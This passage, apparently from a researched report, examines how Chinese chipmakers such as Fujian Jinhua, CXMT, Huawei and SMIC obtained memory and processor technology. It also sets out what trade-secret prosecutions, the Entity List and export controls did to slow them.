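Sidley's lawyers argue that a criminal court is often the hardest and most expensive place to get a result against a foreign competitor, and that civil suits, sanctions and trade measures are other options. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, faulted Google's security, calling its handling of the threat from its own staff "horrific". Google could have discovered Ding's absence by comparing the location of his laptop, in China, with that of his badge, in California.

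## Two Chinese memory makers accused of copying

China had no significant DRAM maker of its own in 2016, when two new companies entered the industry with government funding. Fujian Jinhua was building a factory in Jinjiang, and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) was starting up in Hefei. Foreign prosecutors later linked each company to a foreign competitor's trade secrets. Jinhua's factory stopped work in late 2018, a few months before full production was due. CXMT is now the fourth-largest DRAM maker in the world.

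In 2018 the United States cut Jinhua off from American machines and did nothing similar to CXMT. Export controls may not explain the whole difference in how the two companies fared, because they also differed in how they got the technology and how soon anyone noticed.

### How Micron's files reached UMC

Jinhua had no process for making DRAM, so in May 2016 it agreed to pay the Taiwanese foundry UMC to develop one. The two companies would own the result jointly, according to SemiMedia's *UMC announces suspension of cooperation with Jinhua* (2018). UMC made logic chips, not DRAM, so it hired people from the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, the American memory maker.

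The US Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case* describes what happened next, much of which UMC later admitted. Stephen Chen, one of the people UMC hired, became a senior vice president and led the negotiations with Jinhua. He then recruited J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang, who brought Micron's confidential information with them. Son, Lee and Kim (2026) report in *China’s CXMT Stole Samsung’s Semiconductor Technology* that one employee had downloaded about 900 documents just before resigning.

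UMC's IT department found Micron material on Ho's computer. In response, Chen approved two laptops disconnected from the company's network so that staff could keep using the files unnoticed. Wang used one file to adjust UMC's design rules, which set the minimum size and spacing of a chip's features. When Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices, Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide papers, USB drives and a laptop. That month Chen became president of Jinhua and took charge of its factory.

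Micron sued in the United States in December 2017. A trial court in Taichung, Taiwan, later sentenced three UMC employees to prison terms of 4.5 to 6.5 years and fined UMC NT$100 million (about $3.4 million), according to Wccftech.

### How the Entity List entry worked

On 30 October 2018 the US government added Jinhua to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018) explains that a committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a company by majority vote. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company is acting against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It does not need a conviction. Removing a company requires a unanimous vote.

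Suppliers then needed a licence to send Jinhua anything covered by American export rules, including software and technical know-how, and officials would refuse applications by default. Only shipments already on their way were exempt.

The US Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) explains why the department put Jinhua on the entity list. The company was close to completing a large DRAM factory, and its output, "in light of the likely U.S.-origin technology", threatened American companies that supplied memory for military systems. The alleged theft therefore contributed to the decision, but the department never had to prove it. The trade lawyer Douglas Jacobson, quoted in DW's *US bans sales to Fujian Jinhua*, called the move "a dramatic expansion of the use of the entity list for economic purposes".

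### What emptied the factory

Staff from the American equipment maker Applied Materials left on the day of the announcement, according to Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018). Two other American equipment makers, KLA and Lam Research, also recalled their engineers. ASML, although Dutch, pulled out within days and abandoned work on a second line. Equipment deliveries stopped.

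UMC suspended its cooperation on 31 October and later dissolved its DRAM team. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported that more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent to Jinhua had gone home, and that Jinhua's remaining production would halt by March 2019 as imported materials ran out.

The order of events clearly indicates that the Entity List caused the project's collapse. Micron's lawsuit had been running for ten months, yet the South China Morning Post reported that the project had been going at full speed less than a month before the newspaper's visit. An American grand jury had indicted UMC and Jinhua in September, but the case became public only in November, when the equipment engineers were already leaving. UMC pleaded guilty two years later. The only part of the collapse that the criminal case might have helped cause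 is UMC's decision to dissolve its team, since UMC's shares trade in New York and it had a lot to lose in an American court.

Jinhua had not yet reached full production, so nobody knows how good its chips would have been. The listing stopped a $6 billion factory that might have struggled anyway, because Jinhua's partner was new to DRAM.

### A guilty plea and an acquittal

UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020 to one count of trade secret theft and paid a $60 million fine, about 1% of what Jinhua's factory had cost. EMSNow's *UMC and US Department of Justice reach Plea Agreement* reports that prosecutors in return dropped the other charges against UMC, including conspiracy to commit economic espionage. UMC also agreed to help prosecutors convict Jinhua.

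In February 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua after a non-jury trial because prosecutors had not proved that the company misappropriated Micron's data. Air Freight News' *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case* adds that Chen, Ho and Wang never appeared in court, and that the United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or China. The acquittal is compatible with UMC's plea. Micron's secrets reached UMC, where Wang used at least one file, but the judge was not persuaded that Jinhua had taken them.

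Micron had already settled with Jinhua. In May 2023 the Chinese government barred Micron's chips from critical infrastructure, and in December Micron and Jinhua agreed to drop all claims against each other. Micron also promised to invest another 4.3 billion yuan in its Chinese packaging plant. The ban may well have made Micron more eager to settle. If so, it is an example of how a state can weaken a foreign company's lawsuit without interfering in the court case.

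The acquittal did not by itself take Jinhua off the Entity List, because the committee applies a lower standard. While the case was pending, Jinhua complained that the listing threatened its existence. But in August 2023 a chip industry association warned that Jinhua had become part of a network of secret factories that Huawei was building.

### Project Hefei

Son and colleagues report that CXMT hired engineers directly from Micron, from Taiwan's memory industry and from the German companies Infineon and Qimonda, and that it acquired DRAM patents that originated at Qimonda. Buying patents is legal, and these would have given CXMT some protection against lawsuits by established memory makers once it began to export.

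CXMT's most important recruits came from Samsung. CXMT offered them at least twice their old salary after tax and guaranteed some up to 3 billion won (about $2 million), according to *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026). On paper, some joined through a fertiliser company, and CXMT's executives referred to Samsung by the code name "Yellow Mountain".

They wanted Samsung's process recipe plan for 18-nanometre DRAM, which Korean reports also call "10-nanometre-class". The plan lists every manufacturing step in order, with the machine and settings for each. The number of steps is 600, 615 or 620, depending on the source. Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT* mentions gas flow ratios and settings for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in printing circuits.

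Korean prosecutors say CXMT wrote a timetable for all this, called Project Hefei, in about August 2016. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* cites the court in its headline, but the details come from the prosecution's account in leaked court documents. The table compares the alleged plan with what happened.

| Stage | Alleged plan | Outcome |
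|---|---|---|
| Obtain Samsung's recipe | September 2016 | September 2016, according to investigators |
| Recruit key Samsung engineers | October 2016 | Recruitment from 2016 onwards |
| Finish research and development | July 2017 | No reliable date |
| Start production | August 2018, at 10,000 wafers a month | First products in about 2019; 18-nanometre mass production in 2023 |

CXMT had first tried to work from what its engineers collectively remembered. The results were poor, according to a former Samsung employee surnamed Jeon, who handled CXMT's equipment spending. Then a Samsung process engineer surnamed Park joined. Investigators found that Park had copied process information by hand onto 12 notebook pages before leaving Samsung.

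Prosecutors told the court that CXMT's recipe grew from 536 steps to 615. *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (이, 2026) links the change to the arrival of a specialist in ion implantation machines, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. 채 links the completed recipe to Park, who may be that specialist. The order of the steps hardly changed after that.

### What the Korean courts have decided

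South Korea's Industrial Technology Protection Act gives extra protection to government-designated national core technologies, including Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM process. It requires specialists in these technologies to sign confidentiality agreements, provides for oversight of their job changes, and makes it a crime to leak the technology abroad. As under Taiwan's law, prosecutors can bring a serious charge without linking the thief to a foreign government.

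In April 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Jeon to seven years in prison. It found that he had taken part in the scheme and used Samsung's technology knowing it had leaked. It cited one mitigating factor, doubt about whether Samsung had paid its staff enough for keeping its secrets. On 22 October the Seoul High Court cut the sentence to five years because Jeon had not worked directly on development and was testifying in the other trials. Both sides then had seven days to appeal.

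The case against CXMT's first head of development, a former Samsung manager surnamed Kim, has been slower. An appeal court sentenced Kim to six years in prison and a fine of 200 million won (about $140,000). In February 2026 the Supreme Court sent the case back because the lower court had not ruled separately on acquiring, using and passing on the secrets. In July, 유 (2026), in *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야*, reported a later sentence of six years and four months, which may be the result of the Supreme Court's decision.

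Prosecutors charged ten more people in late 2025, including Jeon and Kim's successor. Park is in China, and Interpol has circulated a request for his arrest.

Korean courts have therefore accepted that Samsung's technology leaked and that people at CXMT used it. The further claim that CXMT's leaders intended to steal the recipe from the start comes from Jeon's testimony. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM* quotes him saying that CXMT had no research facilities when it was founded and "no intention of developing technology through its own research".

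Jeon's evidence is useful but imperfect. He denied everything at his first trial and changed his account after he was sentenced to seven years. His sentence was then cut by two years, partly because he cooperated. He said he had worked only on processes down to 40 nanometres and knew nothing about the 18-nanometre one, so he could hardly have recognised Samsung's recipe by reading it.

Jeon based his certainty on CXMT's spending. In 2018 the company ordered all the machines for a production line at once, for about 1.5 trillion won, or roughly $1 billion. He told the court that nobody would do that without a recipe sure to work. This is a reasonable inference about a commercial company, but a government-backed one might take the risk without such a recipe.

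Most of the other defendants say they did not know that anyone had stolen the recipe, and that the former Samsung engineers built the process from their combined experience and memory. If so, much of what they used might count as general skill and not as a trade secret. Jeon said at his first trial that engineers could reproduce the recipe from memory, but on appeal he called this impossible. The Korean cases are against individuals, so CXMT has not had to answer the accusations there, and its former employees' defence is the closest the courts have heard to a reply from the company.

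### How much time the recipe saved

Samsung spent five years and 1.6 trillion won, or well over $1 billion, developing its 18-nanometre process. Prosecutors allege that CXMT planned to finish development within ten months of obtaining the recipe. If they are right, CXMT expected to save about four years.

Any latecomer that bought the same kinds of machines and hired people who had used them would have had some of that saving. If those advantages alone had halved Samsung's five years, the recipe would have saved about 20 months. A saving of roughly two to four years is therefore plausible if the planned ten months was realistic. If the defendants are right that they could have rebuilt the process from memory, the saving was much smaller.

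CXMT also missed the timetable. It began mass production at 18 nanometres in 2023, about five years after the target date and seven years after Samsung developed its process. However, CXMT made its first products on a 19-nanometre process from about 2019. Companies measure these dimensions differently, so the earlier process may have drawn on the same recipe, in which case CXMT was about a year late.

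Trade secret law did little to slow any of this. Investigators found the evidence only in 2022, when Kim became involved in a separate case about leaked equipment technology. They searched a server and found a presentation file with photographs of Samsung's recipe. The first judgment against Jeon came nine and a half years after Park copied out his notes.

Samsung's internal security may have slowed the copying more than the law did. The engineer presumably copied the 615 steps by hand because the files could not be downloaded, and fitting about 50 steps on each of 12 pages left little room for machine settings. But the photographs suggest that CXMT eventually had more information than the notebook contained.

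Son and colleagues want Korean courts to be able to ban the use of leaked technology before anyone is indicted. Such a ban could help against a company with a factory or customers in South Korea, but not against a production line in Hefei.

### What the recipe could not supply

A chipmaker with a recipe still needs the machines for each step. Jinhua had foreign engineers in its factory helping to install and adjust its machines, and it suddenly lost them. CXMT could still buy foreign equipment in 2018, and it kept access to its suppliers while it was equipping its first production lines.

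The recipe did not remove the need for experienced staff either. CXMT went on hiring Koreans to bring the process into mass production. According to prosecutors, three members of its second development team each earned between 1.5 billion and 3 billion won over four to six years, or three to five times their Samsung salaries. Such high pay suggests that the job required more than following written instructions. In a process with a thousand steps, like the earlier example, a company may need people who can find the few that are ruining the yield.

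A copier also learns little about Samsung's later products from its 2016 process. In June 2026, CXMT still needed to raise its yield on DDR5, the current standard for ordinary memory, according to *China's CXMT to Supply Tens of Trillions of Won Worth of DRAM* (Lee, 2026). By then Samsung and SK Hynix had advanced by several generations.

### How large CXMT has become

Reports of CXMT's share of the DRAM market range from about 5%, in 유's July 2026 article, to 10%, in the September Tom's Hardware article about Project Hefei. Neither article gives a date for its figure. The market researcher Omdia, cited by Son and colleagues, puts the share at 1% in 2022 and 7.6% in the first quarter of 2026. The 5% figure may be older, and the 10% figure may be a forecast or rounded.

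The figures may also measure different things. Market researchers usually count revenue, but others count wafers or the amount of memory produced. If a company made 10% of the world's DRAM and charged 25% less than its competitors, its share of revenue would be about 7.7%. The Omdia figures are the better guide because they have dates and come from one firm.

CXMT's growth exposes it to some legal risk. Its sales outside China rose from 36.9% to 63.8% of its total, according to Song's *China's CXMT Gains Global Foothold with Huawei and Xiaomi* (2026). TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* reports that legal experts expect Samsung might take the Korean testimony to the US International Trade Commission and ask for an import ban. A ban would hurt CXMT more today than in 2019, but many of its chips go abroad inside other companies' phones, which the commission's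 usual order would not cover.

### Why HBM matters more than market share

CXMT has succeeded in ordinary DRAM but not yet in HBM. In June 2026 Lee described a persistent gap between CXMT and its rivals Samsung and SK Hynix. By then CXMT had won a multi-year contract to supply server memory to the Chinese internet company Tencent, had broken ground on a new DRAM plant in Shanghai, and was planning to raise about 6 trillion won (roughly $4 billion) by selling shares. Server memory is useful in an AI data centre, but it is too slow to replace the HBM in an accelerator.

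HBM is made from DRAM dies, so CXMT could not have attempted it without first learning to make ordinary memory. The maker then has to thin the dies, create thousands of vertical connections through them and bond them into a stack. Samsung's 18-nanometre recipe would not help with the bonding, where losses multiply with each layer. If each of 12 dies bonds successfully 99% of the time, 89% of the stacks work. At 95%, only 54% do, and each failure can waste good dies.

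Once Chinese accelerator makers use up the HBM that Samsung shipped before the December 2024 export controls, the number of accelerators they can build will depend heavily on how many HBM stacks CXMT or another Chinese company can make. If a foundry doubled its output of logic dies, accelerator makers would still need twice as much HBM to double the number of finished accelerators.

### Whether the listing explains the difference

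Jinhua's history is enough to show that the Entity List stopped the factory, because suppliers left when the US listed Jinhua, not when Micron sued. The comparison with CXMT is much weaker evidence about whether Jinhua would otherwise have become a major DRAM maker.

Jinhua depended on UMC for its technology and for about 300 engineers, and UMC had American investors and customers to protect. CXMT employed its own engineers and could have kept most of them after a similar listing, but it would have lost access to American machines. The chip analyst Linley Gwennap told Reuters in 2018 that building a leading factory without them was "pretty much impossible".

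Differences between the victims also mattered. Micron is American, found out early and had the support of a government that could block the supply of machines. Its dispute with UMC and Jinhua had also become public, and it faced patent suits in China. South Korea's government controlled far less of the equipment CXMT needed, and the leak from Samsung went undetected for six years. If Korean investigators had found Park's notes in 2017, Samsung might have asked Washington for help while CXMT's first factory was still half empty.

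CXMT eventually faced American controls in October 2022, when new rules restricted sales of equipment to Chinese factories making DRAM at 18 nanometres or below. Its market share still rose more than sevenfold between 2022 and early 2026. The rules were narrower than an Entity List entry like Jinhua's. CXMT also had working production lines by then and years of practice running them, whereas Jinhua in October 2018 had a new building and a team that was mostly on loan.

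## How China came to make its own AI processors

CXMT had working production lines before American controls applied to it, but Huawei lost access to its foundry when it was about to need one. In 2020 Huawei planned to make an AI accelerator on TSMC's 7-nanometre process, which Nvidia adopted for its GPUs that year. New American rules then forced TSMC to drop Huawei as a customer. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Huawei's Eric Xu said in the autumn of 2026 that the company's Ascend accelerators were outselling Nvidia's in China, although each chip was far weaker than Nvidia's best.

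### Designers trained at Nvidia and AMD

According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an early-2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, Huawei was good at designing AI chips long before it lost access to TSMC's manufacturing. Huawei also had customers waiting, because the Chinese leadership had ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to replace foreign technology within three years.

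Several of Huawei's Chinese competitors drew their founders or staff from American companies. Zhang Jianzhong ran Nvidia's business in China before founding Moore Threads in 2020. Former AMD staff founded Enflame in 2018 and MetaX in 2020, and Biren, founded in 2019, also recruited from American chip companies. Nvidia and AMD are not known to have sued any of these founders over trade secrets. The two companies may have had no case if the founders took only general skills with them.

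Biren's history comes close to an experiment in how losing a foreign foundry affects a Chinese chip designer. In August 2022 Biren presented the BR100, a 7-nanometre accelerator that, by its own figures, outperformed Nvidia's A100. Two months later the United States extended its export controls to advanced AI chips for any Chinese customer, and TSMC reportedly suspended production for Biren. Biren had designed a competitive chip in about three years, but it had no comparable foundry to replace TSMC.

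Stolen design files seem to have mattered less than people. According to CSIS, hackers took source code and sensitive information about Nvidia's graphics cards in 2022. The attack does not seem to have come from China, and no public evidence links a Chinese accelerator to those files. Huawei can also adopt Nvidia's ideas without stolen files. Epoch AI points out that Huawei's 2026 accelerator, the Ascend 950, has added hardware for running many calculations in step, the method on which CUDA is built. Copyright would not prevent this, though Nvidia may have patents on particular ways of implementing the method.

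### Withdrawn licences and updates

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Arm told its staff to suspend business with Huawei because some Arm designs contained American technology. That October, Arm concluded that it could keep supplying Huawei with its current architecture and the next one because both were British in origin. Huawei already had a licence to design its own processor cores around Arm's instruction set. Its Ascend chips do their AI arithmetic in Huawei's own cores, so a longer break with Arm would have hurt its phone and server processors more than Ascend.

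Arm has withheld newer designs from other Chinese customers. In 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell its fastest server cores to Alibaba because it did not expect Britain and the United States to grant export licences. Alibaba was willing to pay for the designs, so the obstacle was export controls rather than intellectual property.

AMD's dealings with the Chinese company Hygon show how much a licensee can keep after the licensor stops supplying new designs. In 2016 AMD agreed to license its server processor technology to a Chinese joint venture for $293 million. The United States put Hygon on the Entity List in June 2019, and AMD supplied no later designs. Hygon kept the first design and developed its own successors from it.

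The American design-software companies also stopped supporting Huawei in 2019. Huawei's engineers could keep old versions running, but design software needs regular updates to match each foundry's process. In March 2023 Huawei announced that it and its Chinese partners had developed tools for chips at 14 nanometres and above. Five months later it released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Huawei had evidently designed a more advanced chip than those tools could handle, presumably with foreign software it already had.

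Other Chinese designers kept their access until the 2025 halt, which lasted about five weeks. A new accelerator takes years to design, so the halt shows little about how a permanent one would affect them.

### The foreign direct product rule

The Entity List stopped American companies from supplying Huawei, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, could at first keep making Huawei's chips. The United States closed this gap with the foreign direct product rule. The rule requires an American licence for a foreign-made product if the product, or the major equipment in the plant that made it, is the direct product of certain American technology or software. In May 2020 the Commerce Department applied the rule to chips made to Huawei's designs, and in August it extended the rule to almost any chip meant for Huawei. Nearly every advanced foundry uses American machines, so the rule covered TSMC, which stopped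 shipping to Huawei that September.

Patent law contains a similar idea, since a patent on a process also covers goods made directly by it. But when an American company sells TSMC an etching machine, the sale generally uses up the company's patent rights in that machine, and TSMC may etch chips for anyone. Under the foreign direct product rule, the American government can still decide whose chips TSMC may etch with it.

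The rule, unlike an American patent, can cover a chip made in Taiwan for use in China, even one that Huawei designed entirely by itself. The government can enforce the rule without first winning a lawsuit, and the restriction does not expire after twenty years as a patent does.

The rule still depends on foundries having something to lose by breaking it. TSMC does, because it needs American machines and sells mostly to American customers. SMIC sells mainly to Chinese customers and still makes 7-nanometre chips on American equipment, which CSIS considers illegal under the controls. The rule is therefore hardly easier to enforce inside China than a foreign patent. But the United States can punish SMIC by withholding new machines or spare parts, which a patent owner usually can't do.

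### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

A foundry can obey the rule only if it knows who its customer is. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, a Chinese company that has denied doing business with Huawei. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for the Ascend 910B. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the figure at about 3 million and blames TSMC for not making basic checks on its customer.

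Even the lower figure, 2 million dies, was a large benefit to Huawei, because SMIC would have needed more than six months of its entire 7-nanometre production to make as many. According to CSIS, SMIC got about 16 fully working dies of this kind from each wafer and made some 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres, so 2 million dies would have taken 125,000 wafers. Huawei's next accelerator, the 910C, uses two of the dies, so TSMC's output was enough for a million 910Cs before packaging, where about a quarter failed.

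This required no copying, because Huawei owned the design and TSMC was paid to make the dies with its own process. In January 2025 the United States tightened the rules again, requiring foundries to treat most advanced chips as restricted unless an approved company designed or packaged them.

### Printing 7-nanometre chips without EUV

Huawei's other supplier, SMIC, has never had an EUV machine. It uses the previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which shines light through a layer of water to sharpen the image. The narrowest line a lithography machine can print is roughly k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k cannot go below 0.25 for regularly repeating lines. The limit is about 36 nanometres for immersion DUV, which has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, and about 10 nanometres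 for the usual EUV machine, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33.

With equal gaps between them, 36-nanometre lines repeat every 72 nanometres, and factories find about 80 more practical. The finest wires in a 7-nanometre process repeat about every 40. Chipmakers get there by multiple patterning, which uses several rounds of processing to form one layer. A common version works like this:

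1. The lithography machine prints lines that repeat every 80 nanometres, and the factory etches them into a temporary layer.
2. A deposition machine coats everything with a thin film, including the sides of the lines.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides.
4. A second etch removes the original lines. Two thin walls now stand where each line was, so the walls repeat every 40 nanometres.
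5. The factory uses the walls as a stencil to etch the layer below, and makes further exposures to cut the lines where the circuit needs gaps.

Repeating the middle steps on the walls halves the spacing again. Another version splits the pattern between two masks and prints them one after the other, and the second exposure must line up with the first to within a few nanometres.

Each extra step takes time and lowers the yield. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, as assumed earlier, 100 extra steps would ruin almost a tenth of the chips.

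TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way in 2018, so SMIC knew the method worked. SMIC's co-chief executive was Liang Mong-song, the former TSMC research manager. SMIC began producing 7-nanometre chips in July 2021, about three years after TSMC. The analysis company TechInsights examined one of them in 2022 and thought the process looked like a close copy of TSMC's. TSMC had earlier won two large settlements from SMIC, but it is not known to have sued over this process. If TechInsights was right, neither TSMC's patents nor its trade secrets kept SMIC from using the technology.

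### SMIC's yield and output

SMIC's yield was much lower than TSMC's. A wafer has room for about 80 Ascend 910B dies of 666 square millimetres each, and industry sources told CSIS in early 2025 that about 20% of the dies worked fully. The Financial Times reported 40%, but CSIS's sources disagreed, and CSIS suggests the newspaper's sources may have counted partly working dies. When Nvidia moved to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020, about 41.5% of its dies were free of defects.

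In the basic yield model, a 20% yield at this size implies about 0.24 fatal defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, a 137-square-millimetre phone processor would have a yield of about 72%, just above the 50–70% that CSIS gives for SMIC's phone chips. This rough agreement is some reason to trust the two estimates, though both come from the same study.

Huawei seems to have designed its next chip around this problem. Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, instead of two of about 665. A wafer would hold about 143 of the smaller dies, and 38% of them would work at the same defect density. SMIC would get around 54 good dies per wafer instead of 16, and about twice the total area of working silicon. The 950 uses a newer SMIC process, so its defect density may be different. SMIC has also had nearly two years of practice since CSIS collected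 its figures, so yields have probably risen.

CSIS reported that SMIC aimed to make 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres by the end of 2025. If all those wafers had been used for Ascend chips at a 20% yield, Huawei could have finished about 300,000 accelerators a month after packaging losses, or 3.6 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026, some of them with dies from TSMC.

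Phones account for part of the difference. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026), Huawei has shipped over 100 million products with its own Kirin processors since 2023. If each contained one chip of 137 square millimetres and 70% of the chips worked, SMIC would have needed about 8,000 wafers a month for them. The HBM shortage is probably a bigger constraint. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues named it as the bottleneck in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* in September 2025.

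According to Epoch AI, SMIC's newest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its next generation of chips. Epoch expects SMIC to remain at roughly 5 nanometres until at least 2030. SMIC could move past 5 nanometres by adding more rounds of patterning, but each round makes the chips slower and more expensive to produce.

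### Machines for SMIC

According to CSIS, SMIC could not expand its 7-nanometre production because it ran short of American machines for etching, deposition and inspection. Lithography was not the limit, since SMIC had bought enough ASML immersion machines for 85,000 advanced wafers a month before Dutch controls took effect in 2023. Multiple patterning requires a lot of etching and deposition, and a factory that can't inspect its wafers properly takes longer to find the causes of defects.

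The controls allowed sales of some of these machines to Chinese factories that promised to make only older chips. CSIS's sources said two such companies, SiEn and Pensun, bought more than they could use and sold the surplus to SMIC. The machines had reached SMIC's factory by early 2025, along with others from a Huawei plant in Dongguan. A licence condition on where a machine may operate was about as hard to enforce in China as a contract term.

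Chinese companies now make many of these machines themselves, and an earlier dispute suggests why patents did not prevent that. The American company Veeco accused AMEC, a Chinese maker of chip equipment, of using its designs, and in 2017 an American court ordered one of AMEC's suppliers to stop selling it parts. AMEC sued Veeco in Fujian over its own patents. Within weeks, CSIS reports, the court there granted AMEC an injunction without hearing Veeco's defence, and the companies settled early in 2018. The disputed machines were for making LEDs, so the case is only a partial guide to advanced chips. The American order did have an effect, though, because the supplier was within the court's jurisdiction.

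Lithography has been much harder to replace. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that China had begun producing its own immersion machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) put the rate at five a year, compared with 130 for ASML. China imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024, so five a year would replace only a small part of that supply.

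The Chinese machines also contain foreign parts. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, cites a Financial Times report that Huawei is funding lithography suppliers and pushing SMIC to use their machines. The best of these machines has lenses from the German company Zeiss, which sells them only to ASML. The lenses presumably came from old ASML machines or through an intermediary.

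### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a working prototype of an EUV machine. The investigation, published in Daily Sabah as *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), relied mainly on two people with knowledge of the project, who said a team of former ASML engineers had completed the prototype in early 2025. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not made a working chip by the time of the report.

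ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. The team used parts from older ASML machines, bought other parts second-hand through intermediaries, and fitted restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble parts from lithography machines while a camera films each desk. Staff who reassemble a part successfully get a bonus.

The former ASML employees seem to have mattered more than the parts. Reuters' sources thought that reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible without these employees. In 2019, China began recruiting chip experts abroad, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. It mainly targeted recently retired engineers of Chinese birth, because they knew a great deal and had fewer professional ties to worry about.

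ASML's employees sign confidentiality agreements, but the company can't control where they go after they leave, and European privacy law limits how far it can track them. Reuters could not establish whether ASML had sued anyone over the project. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and found former colleagues working under aliases. Such secrecy would make it very hard for ASML to learn, let alone prove, which of its secrets the laboratory was using.

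Optics are now the main problem. An EUV machine fires lasers at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second and focuses the resulting light with mirrors that take Zeiss months to make. A research institute in Changchun connected the light source to a Chinese optical system, but the optics still need a lot of work. The engineers from ASML could not supply the skill to make these mirrors, because ASML buys them from Zeiss.

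The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Neither date refers to mass production. ASML had a prototype in 2001, and customers began commercial production with its machines in 2019. The same 18-year gap would put China's commercial production in 2043. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history to suggest the late 2030s for large-scale commercial use of Chinese EUV machines, and the mid-2030s for immersion machines that can make 7-nanometre chips. China has the advantage of knowing which approach worked, but it would have to replace many of ASML's 5,100 suppliers.

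News since then has not changed the situation much. In October 2026 Richard Yu of Huawei confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made and would be on the market in three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives its output as 15 watts. ASML needed about 250 watts for its first production machines.

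Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thought announcements of Chinese progress might be meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. Ahn had heard similar claims about a less advanced Chinese machine years earlier and still didn't know of a factory using it for mass production.

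### Ascend and Nvidia in 2026

Epoch AI has published the most detailed recent comparison of the two companies. The table uses the Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory, which Huawei planned to release in the last quarter of 2026. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. Epoch expresses total output as the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same rated computing power.

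| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Speed at low (4-bit) precision | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes per second | 8 terabytes per second |
| Approximate price | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 |
| Accelerators in 2026, all models | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total output in 2026 | 880,000 H100s | 23 million H100s |

Huawei's output is therefore a quarter of Nvidia's in units but less than 4% in computing power. At the somewhat higher precision often used for training, the 950DT is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. That puts Huawei about four years behind. The gap in value for money is smaller. At Epoch's assumed price, a B300 does 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar as a 950DT and has the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

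Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators will use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use a different, slower type of memory, and the rest will use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. These figures are medians from Epoch's model, which has several uncertain inputs, especially the amount of smuggled memory. Even at the extremes of Epoch's range, Huawei has no more than 6% of Nvidia's computing power.

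Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 accelerators, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and Huawei plans to link 8,192 in the next version. Distant chips in a system that large have to share connections, so its performance will depend heavily on the task and on Huawei's software, which is less mature than CUDA. One of Huawei's largest sites, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the estimated capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

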